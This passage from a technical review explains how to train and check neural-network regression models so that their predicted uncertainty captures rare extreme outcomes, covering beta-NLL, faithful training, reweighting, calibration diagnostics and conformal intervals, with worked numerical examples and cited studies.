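Failures can also look random because an input is missing, such as whether the road is wet. Suppose 1 run in 100 ends at 10, as before, and the team starts recording this input. It finds that a tenth of the runs, including all the extreme ones, took place on wet roads. On wet roads, 1 run in 10 is therefore extreme, and the best Gaussian has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. This Gaussian gives a 9 percent chance of exceeding 5, close to the true 10 percent, although the new input does not identify which wet runs will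 fail.

A simulator can also record the random sensor errors in each run. If these errors explain the failures, the engineer knows that sensor noise triggers them and can try to make the controller less sensitive to it. But nobody knows the sensor errors before a run, so a model can't use them to predict which future runs will fail.

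## Training the network so that it learns the rare extremes

If an extreme test gives nearly the same outcome each time it is repeated, a network can in principle learn to predict that outcome. The ordinary NLL makes this slow because it divides each error's effect on the predicted mean by the predicted variance. Several proposed changes to the training differ in how strongly they move the mean towards an extreme outcome, and in how much harm they do if that outcome was noise.

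### Reducing the influence of the predicted variance

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each test's NLL by a power of its own predicted variance. They call the result $\beta$-NLL:

$$\mathcal L_\beta=\big\lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}(x)\big\rfloor\left(\frac{\log\sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}\right)$$

The brackets $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ mark a factor that training treats as a fixed number. Without them, the network could lower the loss by changing the factor itself. At $\beta=1$, the best variance would then be 0.37 at every input, whatever the errors. With the brackets, the gradients are

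$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_\beta}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}},\qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L_\beta}{\partial\sigma^2}=\frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^{4-2\beta}}$$

At $\beta=0$ the loss is the ordinary NLL, which weights each error by the inverse variance. At $\beta=0.5$ the weight is the inverse standard deviation. At $\beta=1$ all errors have equal weight, and the gradient on the mean is the same as for squared error. For every $\beta$, the gradient on the variance is zero when the predicted variance equals the squared error, so the predicted variance still follows the error and shrinks as the mean improves.

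The table shows the earlier extreme test, where the error and the predicted standard deviation are both 10, and the earlier ordinary test, where both are 0.1. The last column is the sum of the sizes of all gradients if 10 of 10,000 tests are extreme.

| $\beta$ | Gradient on the mean, extreme test | Gradient on the mean, ordinary test | Share of the total from the ten extreme tests |
|---|---|---|---|
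| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 9% |

At $\beta=0.5$, every test whose standard deviation matches its error has a gradient of 1, so the ten extreme tests count the same as any other ten of the 10,000. The loss no longer suppresses them, but it doesn't compensate for their rarity.

A value of 0.5 also loses little precision if the extremes are noise. In the earlier example of averaging 20 measurements, weighting by the inverse standard deviation gives a standard error of 0.04 m, almost as low as the 0.03 m from inverse-variance weighting.

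Seitzer and colleagues recommend 0.5 because in their experiments it gave the best general trade-off between an accurate mean and a high likelihood. The table shows their test results on the two simulated robotics tasks described earlier. The last column gives the number of standard regression datasets, out of 12, on which the RMSE was statistically indistinguishable from the best. The Student-t network, discussed below, predicts a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian.

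| Training loss | ObjectSlide RMSE | ObjectSlide log-likelihood | Robot arm RMSE | Robot arm log-likelihood | Datasets with RMSE among the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL ($\beta=0$) | 0.0192 | 7.97 | 0.00163 | 18.72 | 5 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 0.0064 | 9.28 | 0.00096 | 24.68 | 7 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.0074 | 6.58 | 0.00102 | 21.32 | 9 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 | – | 0.00103 | – | 12 |
| Student-t | 0.0155 | 11.30 | 0.00117 | 30.44 | 5 |

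On ObjectSlide, a $\beta$ of 0.5 cut the RMSE to a third of its value under the NLL. On the standard datasets, a larger $\beta$ gave more accurate means, though no value matched the accuracy of training with squared error. The likelihood did not always improve. In depth estimation from photographs, a $\beta$ of 0.5 slightly reduced the RMSE but lowered the log-likelihood from −4.5 to −7.5.

The $\beta$-NLL has remained in use. *Halo* fixes $\beta$ at 0.5 for its Gaussian forecasts. Jordahn and colleagues tuned $\beta$ on held-out data and found that the $\beta$-NLL gave slightly more accurate means than other losses on most of their tasks. Its value does not measure a model's quality, because the weights it gives to data points change during training. Seitzer and colleagues advise tracking the ordinary NLL and the RMSE instead.

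These scores are averages over many test inputs, so they are little guide to performance on an isolated one. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*. They trained small networks on 500 points, all but two at inputs between 2.5 and 7.5. The other two, at 0.5 and 9.5, lay exactly on the true curve. With the NLL, the network quickly fitted the crowded region but had a large error at 9.5, and it raised the variance there until the point had almost no effect on training. A $\beta$ of 0.5 did not fully solve the problem, but with a $\beta$ of 1 the predicted mean reached both points. The usual default of 0.5 can therefore be too weak for rare, high-error inputs, although the experiment had only one input variable and two isolated points.

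### Protecting the mean completely

Even at $\beta=1$, learning the variance can disturb the mean, because the two outputs usually share most of the network's layers. Stirn and colleagues prevent this with two changes. They train the mean on squared error, and they stop the variance loss from changing the shared layers. The loss for one test is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2}+\frac{\log\sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{(y-\lfloor\mu(x)\rfloor)^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

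and the variance output also treats the features it receives from the shared layers as fixed numbers. If training starts from the same weights and uses the same random numbers, every update to the mean is identical to the update in a network without a variance output. Stirn and colleagues call a network "faithful" if adding the variance output does not make its mean less accurate. In the toy example, the gradient on the mean is 10, whatever the predicted standard deviation.

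Both changes are necessary. When Stirn and colleagues stopped the variance loss from changing the shared layers but left out the other change, the network failed at the isolated point, as it did with the NLL. With both changes, the predicted mean reached the two isolated points.

The faithful network had the best or tied-best RMSE on all 11 standard datasets. On ship-propulsion data, with outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of 1, its RMSE was 0.025, compared with 0.16 for the network trained with a $\beta$ of 0.5 and 0.53 for the one trained on the NLL. Its likelihood was also the best or tied on all 11, but this comparison excluded any network whose mean predictions were significantly less accurate than those of a network trained on squared error. On the Boston house-price data, for example, the excluded NLL network had a log-likelihood of −2.0, far better than the faithful network's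 −17.4.

Its main drawback is that the predicted variance may be poor. Suppose wet roads make a car's deviation more variable without changing its average. A network that learns its features only to predict the average may discard the information about the road, and the variance output then cannot recover it. An engineer could get an accurate mean but a variance that is little use as a warning. Jordahn and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. In their experiments, the faithful network had a worse NLL than a constant-noise network on six of ten molecular properties.

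*CAAL* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also trains the mean on squared error, but lets the variance loss, weighted by 0.1, change the shared layers. On simulated atmospheric particles, the method improved $R^2$, the share of variation that the model explains, by 9.6 percent with 45.6 percent fewer training examples. The method also includes a new rule for choosing those examples, so the gain cannot be attributed to the loss alone.

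Equal weighting is riskier if an extreme outcome was noise, because a flexible network may memorise a single run that happened to end at 10. Adding reruns of the same input to the training data protects against this. With one outcome of 10 and five of 0, the mean that minimises squared error is 1.7 and the matching standard deviation is 3.7. A Gaussian with these values gives a 19 percent chance of exceeding 5, close to the observed one in six.

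### Training the mean first

A simpler way to protect the mean is to train it before the variance. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023) found that this warm-up often helped considerably, and that it usually mattered less whether the mean then stayed fixed or kept training alongside the variance.

Regularising the mean and variance separately also often made a large difference. The best penalty on the variance was similar to the penalty on the mean or about ten times as large, but never smaller. This agrees with the finding by Wong-Toi and colleagues that a model with a lightly penalised noise network can fit as noise a pattern that the mean should learn. Searching over two penalties takes a lot of computation, but their theory reduces this to a search over a single number.

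Training in stages works only if the first stage runs long enough. If it stops before the mean has learned the extremes, the second stage learns the remaining errors as noise. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that many reported failures of the NLL arose because researchers stopped training when the NLL on held-out data was lowest, rather than when the mean's error was lowest.

Jordahn and colleagues also propose fitting the variance only after training the mean. They freeze a network trained with constant noise, then use held-out data to fit simple linear variance outputs to its intermediate layers, which may retain information that the last layer has lost. On four of the ten molecular properties, the NLL was between −3.16 and −3.46, compared with −2.90 to −2.99 for the best jointly trained network for each property. The method was at least as good as joint training on most other tasks, but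 $\beta$-NLL beat it on a dataset of California house prices.

On one molecular property, 200 held-out examples were enough for the method to outperform joint training. That would be too few to learn how the variance behaves at rare extremes, because if one example in 1,000 is extreme, a random set of 200 has only an 18 percent chance of containing at least one.

Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, extend staged training to BNNs:

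1. An ordinary network learns the mean, assuming constant noise.
2. With that mean fixed, a second network learns the noise variance from the squared errors.
3. With that variance fixed, a BNN starts from the first network's mean and learns an updated mean and the epistemic uncertainty.

The second and third steps can be repeated, but one repetition was enough for convergence on every dataset. The second step replaces the Gaussian NLL with a loss based on the gamma distribution. If the mean is correct and the noise is Gaussian with variance $s^2$, the squared error follows a gamma distribution with mean $s^2$. Fitting that distribution avoids the high powers of the variance that make the Gaussian NLL's gradients unstable.

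Yi and Bessa tested the scheme on simulated materials under deformation, where they knew the true noise. With 50 training sequences, the RMSE was 15.1 when the second step used the gamma loss and 24.7 when it used $\beta$-NLL. With 1,000 sequences, the values were 4.8 and 5.8. The gamma loss also brought the predicted noise closer to the true noise at every training size. Training with one repetition took 378 seconds, compared with about 100 seconds for a jointly trained BNN and 410 seconds for an ordinary network with a search over five values of $\beta$.

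Whether the network learns a rare extreme depends on the first step, where an error of 10 has a gradient of 10. If the predicted mean reaches the extreme outcome in that step, the network learns a small variance in the second step, and the extreme keeps its influence in the third. If the error is still 10, the network can learn a standard deviation of 10 in the second step, and the gradient in the third step falls to 0.1 again. The argument for the gamma loss also relies on the assumption that the error of the mean vanishes as the amount of data grows, which is least plausible where data are scarce.

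The scheme did not always help with outcomes beyond the training range. In one such test, the networks estimated the angle of a chair in an image. With one sampling method, the cooperative BNN had a log-likelihood of −46.6, compared with −4.7 for the jointly trained one. On the ordinary version of the task, the cooperative BNN did better, with −0.1 compared with −2.8. The jointly trained BNN tended to overestimate the noise, which lowers the likelihood on ordinary images but probably helped when the predicted mean was badly wrong. Yi and Bessa also found that unfamiliar inputs raised both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, although only epistemic uncertainty should rise.

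### Priors on the variance and heavier tails

Another way to keep the network from accounting for a large error by predicting a large variance is to penalize extreme variances. Stirn and Knowles (2021), in *Variational Variance*, treat the precision (1 divided by the variance) at each input as unknown. The network predicts a gamma distribution for the precision, and a penalty keeps this distribution close to a prior. Depending on its parameters, the prior can discourage only very small variances or both very small and very large ones. Because every data point has its own precision and penalty, the prior still matters when the dataset is large.

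The prior helps the network learn a rare extreme only if it discourages large variances. If it holds the standard deviation at 3 in the toy example, the gradient on the mean is 1.1 instead of 0.1. The mean can then move towards the extreme, and the variance can shrink as the error does. But if the extreme was noise, the same limit makes the predicted spread too narrow. Choosing the prior therefore requires knowing roughly how noisy the system can be.

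On the robot-arm data, Seitzer and colleagues tested four priors of this kind. Their RMSEs ranged from 0.00104 to 0.00128, better than the NLL but worse than $\beta$-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$. Three of the four had a higher likelihood than $\beta$-NLL. The more elaborate priors roughly doubled the training time.

A heavier-tailed distribution works in the opposite direction. A Student-t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and scale $s$ makes large errors less surprising, and the size of its gradient on the mean is

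$$\frac{(\nu+1)\,|y-\mu|}{\nu s^2+(y-\mu)^2}$$

Under a Student-t likelihood with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, an error of 10 gives a gradient of 0.39 with respect to the predicted mean, compared with 10 under a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The extreme outcome therefore barely moves the mean, even before the network has widened its predicted spread. Training also does less to widen the spread, because the loss is 7.1 instead of 50, leaving out the constants.

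This is the right treatment for outliers that are truly noise, but if the extreme belongs to a learnable pattern, training does little to make the network fit it. For example, on both robotics tasks in the table above, the Student-t loss had a higher likelihood than any $\beta$ but a less accurate mean than $\beta=0.5$, so selecting a model by likelihood would favour it.

The heavy tail makes the predicted probabilities more realistic. In this example, the chance of an outcome more than 10 above the mean is about 1 in 1,000. But if the scale and degrees of freedom are constant, this chance is the same at every input, so it cannot be used to flag a particular test.

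When outcomes fall into two separate groups, a mixture describes them better than any single-peaked distribution. Yi and Bessa show that their scheme can use a mixture density network, which predicts several Gaussians and a probability for each. In the earlier case where 1 outcome in 100 is 10 and the rest are 0, such a network could put 99 percent of the probability near 0 and 1 percent near 10. It would then give the correct probability of exceeding 5, even though it could not predict which run would fail.

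### Giving rare outcomes more weight

None of the methods so far uses the fact that extremes are rare. In imbalanced regression, the study of datasets where some outcome values are scarce, researchers give rare outcomes more influence by multiplying the loss on those examples or drawing them more often during training. *Hybrid Imbalanced Regression Through Unified Data-Level and Algorithm-Level Balancing* (2026) describes an application to machine bearings, where errors count more if the bearing is close to failure.

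In *Output-weighted and relative entropy loss functions for deep learning precursors*, Rudy and Sapsis (2021) significantly improved predictions of extreme events in several simulated systems by using losses that emphasise unusual outcomes. *Harnessing expressive capacity of Machine Learning modeling to represent complex coupling* (2021), a study of space weather, added a penalty only where the true value was high and the prediction fell below a threshold. This improved accuracy for high values without significantly reducing it for low ones. A one-sided penalty is appealing for safety work because underestimating a large deviation is worse than overestimating a small one.

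Networks usually learn from small random batches, many of which contain no extremes. If 10 of 10,000 tests are extreme, 77 percent of batches of 256 contain none of them. *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025) combines weighting with stratified sampling to deal with such batches. If an engineer uses both weighting and oversampling, the two factors multiply. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026) uses the same factor for each, so the effective weight is its square. With this method, a factor of about 32 gives each of the ten extreme tests an effective weight of 1,000.

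Weights that depend on the outcome can bias the mean. In $\beta$-NLL, the weight depends only on the input, so the best mean at each input is still the average outcome there. But suppose that, for identical inputs, 1 run in 100 ends at 10 and the rest end at 0, and that each extreme run has a weight of 99 and each other run a weight of 1. The two groups then have equal total weight, so the best mean is 5, although the average outcome is 0.1. The standard deviation is also 5, and the Gaussian puts the chance of exceeding 5 at 50 percent when it is really 1 percent. Refitting only the variance on unweighted data would not help, because every outcome is still 5 away from the mean.

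Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, go further and raise the weight where the predicted uncertainty is high. They train the variance separately and multiply the squared error of the mean by

$$1+w(y)\,\lfloor\sigma(x)\rfloor$$

where $w(y)$ is larger for rarer outcomes. Even with $w(y)=1$, the toy error of 10 at a standard deviation of 10 has a gradient of 110, which is 1,100 times its value under the NLL. As the error falls, the standard deviation falls too, and the extra weight fades. If the extreme was noise, the error cannot disappear, so the extra weight remains and keeps pulling the mean in the wrong direction.

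Their full method had the best results on two of three error measures for rare outcomes in three datasets, two of face ages and one of virus variants. It was only competitive on the third measure, the plain mean absolute error. The method also changes how the network arranges its internal features, so the results do not isolate the effect of the loss.

Gains of this kind may not carry over to engineering data. Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, tested six established methods on nine sensor-based tasks, with ten random seeds each. Some methods improved accuracy across the outcome range, but the benefit varied between tasks. Errors on rare outcomes were especially sensitive to the seed. An engineer who compares one weighted network with one unweighted network may therefore credit the weighting with an improvement that came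 from the seed.

### What no loss can fix

Giving extreme tests more weight in the loss adds no information about untested inputs. Even a linear function of the 20 Parking inputs has 21 coefficients, so ten critical tests cannot determine it. A network that has memorised all ten outcomes can still be wrong about an eleventh critical test and predict a small variance there. Strong weighting can therefore cause the network to make a wrong prediction with a small variance at an extreme input where it would otherwise have predicted a large variance.

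Generating artificial examples, as *More Data or Better Algorithms* (2025) does for rare outcomes, does not fully solve the problem of learning rare extremes. It may be easy to generate a plausible face for a rare age, but a test halfway between two tests that made a controller fail might be harmless, and only running the simulator can show whether it is. *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates* (2026) makes the same point about surrogates for landslide analysis, where neither weighting nor synthetic data can supply a result that the solver has not computed.

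Equal weighting does not guarantee a good fit in a difficult region either. In *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) trained a small network on squared error to fit a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end, and the network smoothed the oscillations away. A larger network would follow them but overfit elsewhere. Training a separate network on the nearest data for each prediction reduced the median squared error by a factor of 7.6. Their example had 1,000 points and one input, so every prediction had close neighbours to learn from, unlike in a scenario with 20 inputs.

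If the inputs do not contain the cause of an extreme, even unlimited data will not help the network predict which runs fail. The most it can learn from those inputs is how often the failure occurs.

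## Checking whether predicted uncertainty follows the error

No type of model or training loss guarantees that a large predicted standard deviation comes with a large error. An engineer has to compare the two on tests that were not used to train or tune the model. A model can pass most checks of this kind even if its uncertainty is far too small on a few rare inputs.

### The spread and scale of the standard deviations

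The quickest check, which doesn't require observed outcomes, is to plot a histogram of the predicted standard deviations or compute their coefficient of variation, to see whether they differ enough to tell inputs apart.

A wide histogram proves little, though, because the standard deviations may be unrelated to the errors or far too small. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) compared surrogates for the equations that flow simulations use to approximate turbulence, training each on one part of the input range and testing it on the whole range. In one of two such experiments, the standard deviations from a dropout network had a coefficient of variation of 1.7, compared with 1.5 for the GP. Yet the dropout network had by far the lowest likelihood, because it gave some outcomes a very small standard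 deviation. This may be because the network had 40 hidden neurons and switched each one off with a probability of only 0.1 percent, so all of them stayed on in about 96 percent of passes.

Normalised residuals, the errors divided by their predicted standard deviations, test the overall scale of the predicted uncertainty. If the scale is right, they have a mean close to 0 and a variance close to 1. A variance of 4 means that the errors are typically twice as large as predicted. Guth and colleagues note that a histogram of these residuals need not look Gaussian even for a well-calibrated model, but they treat heavy tails as a sign that some errors are larger than the model predicts. A calibration curve gives similar information by comparing nominal and actual coverage at many levels, for example by checking whether the 80 percent intervals contain 80 percent of the outcomes.

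If there are held-out tests, a wrong scale is easy to correct by multiplying every predicted standard deviation by the standard deviation of the normalised residuals. Rensmeyer, Kramer and Niggemann (2025), in *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials*, needed such a correction for networks that predict the energies of groups of atoms. When they simulated protons moving through a crystal, the RMSE was about twice the disagreement between the sampled networks. They had no separate held-out data, so they estimated the correction during the simulation and started with deliberately wide uncertainty. Their program runs a slow quantum-mechanical calculation only when the predicted uncertainty is high, so if the network were overconfident, the program would skip the calculations that could reveal the error.

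Rescaling can also bring the variance of the normalised residuals to 1 when the predicted uncertainty doesn't follow the error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half, a model might predict these values the wrong way round. The normalised residuals then have a variance of 2.1. Multiplying all the predicted standard deviations by 1.46 brings the variance to 1, but the model still predicts more uncertainty for the easier half.

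### A constant prediction that passes

Consider a system in which 99 percent of inputs have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the remaining 1 percent have errors with a standard deviation of 10. All errors average zero. The mean squared error is

$$0.99\times1^2+0.01\times10^2=1.99$$

and its square root is 1.41. A model that predicts a standard deviation of 1.41 for every input therefore has normalised residuals with a variance of exactly 1, the ideal value. In the rare group, however, the errors are typically 7.1 times the predicted standard deviation. In the common group they are only 0.71 times as large. The average hides both mistakes because the rare 1 percent contributes half of the total variance.

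Overall interval coverage is even more misleading here. The model's 95 percent interval extends 2.77 on either side of the mean and contains 98.7 percent of all outcomes, but only 22 percent of those in the rare group. An engineer who looked only at the overall figure might think the model slightly too cautious and narrow the intervals.

The histogram of normalised residuals has much heavier tails than a Gaussian, which is a clue, but noise with occasional large values at every input would produce similar tails. The histogram does not show which inputs the extreme residuals came from, so an engineer cannot use it to flag those inputs.

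### Bins and rankings

To check whether error rises with predicted uncertainty, an engineer can sort the held-out tests by predicted standard deviation and divide them into bins. In each bin, the RMSE should be close to the square root of the average predicted variance. This check detects the model that swapped the two groups' uncertainties, but not the constant prediction, because every large bin would have an RMSE of about 1.41, as predicted.

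Bins can also hide individual failures. If 999 errors in a bin have a typical size of 0.1 and one error is 3, the RMSE of the bin is 0.14, compared with 0.1 without the large error. When Rensmeyer and colleagues recalculated 1,800 atomic structures of a manganese compound, the error on average increased clearly with the predicted standard deviation, but some structures had a large error despite a low predicted standard deviation. Plotting the individual errors in the bins with the lowest predicted standard deviation, as well as their average, is therefore useful for safety work.

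Those bins also need test inputs that the model did not select. In a simulation of an ethanol molecule, Rensmeyer and colleagues checked the 65 structures for which the network's uncertainty had triggered a slow calculation, and the network's error exceeded the limit on three. It also exceeded the limit on one of 150 structures drawn at random. The random sample is better evidence about the predictions that the program accepted without checking, but one failure in 150 is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent.

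Rank correlation compares the order of the predicted standard deviations with the order of the absolute errors. It ignores scale, so doubling every standard deviation leaves it unchanged. Rare groups also have little effect on it. If a model ranks 99 percent of inputs perfectly but gives its lowest standard deviations to the 1 percent with the largest errors, the rank correlation is still 0.94. A low value can also be misleading. In the example above, a model that correctly predicts standard deviations of 1 for the common group and 10 for the rare group has a rank correlation of only 0.15, because 99 percent of its predictions are tied.

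Wager, Moustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks*, construct a confidence curve by discarding the most uncertain predictions one at a time and recalculating the average error of the rest. The curve falls if the uncertainty is informative. In the example, with correct standard deviations, discarding the most uncertain 1 percent of predictions cuts the RMSE from 1.41 to 1, but it cuts the mean absolute error by only 8 percent, from 0.87 to 0.80. A curve based on RMSE is therefore better at revealing rare large errors. If the predicted uncertainty is constant, the order of discarding is arbitrary and the curve stays flat on average.

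Wager and colleagues also plot an ideal curve, which discards the largest actual errors first. Even a model with perfect standard deviations cannot match this curve, because chance determines the exact size of each error. A fairer comparison is the curve produced by drawing random errors from the predicted distributions.

They used these curves to compare a GP, a random forest and a dropout BNN with a variance output. On a public dataset of Curie temperatures (the temperatures at which materials lose their magnetism), the random forest had the steepest curve, so it was the best of the three at ranking its predictions. But its intervals were the worst calibrated. They were far too narrow, with an average standard deviation of 45 K and an RMSE of 125 K. The BNN had the best-calibrated intervals but the least accurate predictions, with an RMSE of 156 K, compared with 123 K for the GP.

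The contrast was sharper on 1,519 measurements of permanent magnets. The GP explained 93 percent of the variation in one magnetic property and 97 percent in the other, more than either of the other methods. But its confidence curves rose, so the predictions with the lowest predicted uncertainty had larger errors than average. The BNN's curve fell steeply for the property the GP predicted more accurately, but only slowly for the other. This comparison favours the BNN somewhat, because Wager and colleagues chose each BNN's architecture partly for its steep confidence curve and describe no such selection for the GP.

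An engineer who cares about one error limit can use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen prediction with an error above the limit has a higher predicted uncertainty than a randomly chosen one with an error below it. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Rensmeyer and colleagues note that the AUC tends to rise as a model becomes more accurate, because the remaining large errors stand out more, so they plot it against the RMSE. When large errors are rare, finding them can require checking many harmless predictions even if the AUC is high. With 10 large errors among 10,000 predictions, an AUC of 0.95 means that, on average, about 500 harmless predictions rank above each large error.

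### Likelihood beside RMSE

The RMSE provides a reference point for judging a likelihood. For a given set of predicted means, the best constant standard deviation equals the RMSE, and the likelihood is then

$$L_{\text{constant}}=\frac{1}{\text{RMSE}\,\sqrt{2\pi e}}\approx\frac{0.242}{\text{RMSE}}$$

With the same means, no constant standard deviation can give a likelihood above the reference value. If a model exceeds that value on the held-out tests, its uncertainty must vary in a useful way, at least on average. A likelihood below the reference value doesn't show whether the uncertainty varies usefully. In the example with the rare group, the constant prediction has a likelihood of 0.17, equal to the reference value, and the correct standard deviations give 0.24.

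The turbulence study shows why it helps to report both scores. Grogan and colleagues used a problem with two inputs and 80,000 training points, for which they could calculate the true answer everywhere. The table gives the results of the two experiments that left part of the input range out of training. A lower NLL is better.

| Model | RMSE, first experiment | NLL in millions, first | RMSE, second experiment | NLL in millions, second |
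|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 0.018 | −3.6 | 0.028 | −4.4 |
| Ensemble of 40 networks | 0.038 | −5.9 | 0.041 | −5.5 |
| Variational network | 0.028 | −2.8 | 0.082 | −2.0 |
| Dropout network | 0.043 | 1,174 | 0.059 | 22,610 |

The GP was the most accurate in both experiments, but the ensemble had the better likelihood. In the second experiment, the largest errors were not at the inputs farthest from the training data. The ensemble's spread followed the errors better than the other models' uncertainty, which rose with distance. Grogan and colleagues conclude that ensembles are the best choice overall.

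The error maps support a more cautious conclusion for safety work. In the first experiment, the ensemble was overconfident across the untrained region, where the GP's uncertainty was more dependable. In the second, the ensemble was overconfident at the border of the training region. The scores in the table appear to combine the training and untrained regions, so precise predictions inside the training region can offset overconfidence outside it.

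### The rare group alone

The remedy is to repeat every check on the rare group alone. The table does this for the constant prediction of 1.41.

| Check | All inputs | Common 99% | Rare 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 1.41 | 1 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of normalised residuals | 1 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| Outcomes inside the 95% interval | 98.7% | 99.4% | 22% |
| Likelihood | 0.17 | 0.22 | 3 in a trillion |

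The engineer must define the group without looking at the errors. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the 1 percent of tests with the largest normalised residuals will typically have errors of 2.9 predicted standard deviations, because they were selected for their large errors. Choosing tests by their outcome causes a similar bias. If every outcome is pure noise around a correct prediction, the highest 1 percent of outcomes all lie more than 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Defining the group by its inputs, such as sharp bends with hidden lane markings, avoids this problem. All the critical outcomes are still worth examining, but a poor result there does not by itself prove miscalibration.

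These checks can establish less when the group is small. With ten tests from a well-calibrated Gaussian model, the standard deviation of the normalised residuals will fall between 0.57 and 1.43 in 95 percent of samples. Ten tests would therefore expose a predicted standard deviation that is seven times too small, but could easily miss one that is 30 percent too small. To show with 95 percent confidence that an interval covers at least 95 percent of the group, an engineer needs 59 independent tests whose outcomes all fall inside the interval. If the group makes up 1 percent of inputs, a random sample would need about 5,900 tests to include 59 from the group, so it is usually cheaper to test the group deliberately.

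### Conformal prediction intervals

Conformal prediction replaces the Gaussian assumption with a guarantee based on held-out errors. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the common split version:

1. Train any model on one part of the data.
2. Calculate the absolute errors on the other $n$ tests, the calibration set.
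3. To cover a share $1-\alpha$ of outcomes, sort these errors and take the one at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
4. For a new input, predict the interval from $\mu(x)-q$ to $\mu(x)+q$.

With 999 calibration tests and a target of 95 percent, $q$ is the 950th smallest error. If the new test comes from the same source as the calibration tests, its error is equally likely to take any position among the 1,000, so it is no larger than $q$ with at least 95 percent probability. This holds even for a poor model, which just gets wider intervals.

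But the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose 95 percent intervals are always wrong for patients under 25 but right often enough for older patients that overall coverage is still 95 percent. Intervals can miss every outcome in a group that makes up 1 percent of inputs and still cover 95 percent overall if they cover 96 percent of the rest. In the example with errors of 1 and 10, the conformal interval extends 2.03 on either side of the mean. It covers 95 percent of all outcomes but only 16 percent of those in the rare group.

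An engineer would prefer 95 percent coverage at every input, which statisticians call conditional coverage. Earlier proofs, which Barber and colleagues restate, show that for continuous inputs a method can guarantee this without assumptions only if its intervals have infinite expected length. The calibration data almost never include a test at exactly the new input, and without an assumption such as smoothness, the outcome might jump there. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) starts from the same limit and describes how researchers have turned to weaker guarantees.

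One weaker goal is to cover 95 percent of outcomes in every group that makes up at least 1 percent of inputs. A simple method is to require 99.95 percent coverage overall. The intervals then miss at most 0.05 percent of outcomes, and even if all these misses fall in a group with 1 percent of inputs, they make up only 5 percent of that group. In the example, the interval would have to extend 19.6 on either side instead of 2.03, for both easy and hard inputs. A finite interval would also require at least 1,999 calibration tests. The main theorem by Barber and colleagues shows that no method can do substantially better without assumptions.

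If the engineer can define the group in advance and recognise its members from their inputs, the group can have its own calibration set, and 19 tests are enough for a finite 95 percent interval. With ten tests, about the number of critical runs in the Parking training data, a finite interval can guarantee at most 91 percent coverage. The critical runs are not such a group anyway, because nobody knows before a run that it will be critical.

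Another option is to divide each calibration error by its predicted standard deviation, find $q$ for these ratios, and predict the interval $\mu(x)\pm q\,\sigma(x)$. In the example, correct standard deviations of 1 and 10 would give 95 percent coverage in both groups. A constant standard deviation would give the same intervals as without the division. Conformal prediction can correct the scale of a model's uncertainty, but the model still determines which inputs get wider intervals.

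The guarantee also fails if new tests differ systematically from the calibration tests, for example when a team calibrates on ordinary driving and then uses the intervals in a search for failures. Results on familiar data can be misleading. In *Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics*, Kulkarni, Poulakakis and Huang (2026) trained a network on a single 108-second walk to estimate a four-legged robot's velocity from its joints. The network's errors looked Gaussian on that walk but not on a new one.

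In a related simulation, the velocity measurements had a bias that persisted throughout each run. A standard filter that assumed Gaussian noise with zero mean had a normalised squared position error of about 100, when the ideal value in three dimensions is 3, so its errors were nearly six times as large as predicted. A filter that assumed only that the error stayed within given bounds with a chosen probability had values between 1.9 and 4.0. This second filter's predicted uncertainty matched its errors better, but its position estimates were less accurate on average.

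### Ship loads and wave turbulence

Guth and colleagues used two simulators in one of the most direct comparisons of GPs and neural networks on systems with extreme outcomes.

The first calculates how strongly waves bend a ship's hull. The inputs are 2, 4 or 10 numbers that describe a short sequence of waves in a very rough sea, and the outcome is the main component of the bending load over time. The researchers sampled the inputs evenly up to 4.5 standard deviations from the average, so extreme waves were far more common in the data than at sea. The waves before each sequence were random, which added noise of roughly the same size at every input.

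The second simulator solves an equation for waves that occasionally focus into a single extreme wave. The inputs are 2, 4 or 20 numbers that describe the initial state, and the outcome is the highest wave at the end of the simulation. This system has no noise, so all uncertainty about the outcome is epistemic.

The GP used a smooth squared-exponential kernel with a separate length scale for each input. The neural networks had eight hidden layers of 250 neurons. Guth and colleagues obtained epistemic uncertainty from the networks in three ways: an ensemble of eight networks, dropout, and a BNN in which each weight has its own Gaussian distribution. For the ship data, they combined these methods with a single learned noise level, except in one version of the ensemble.

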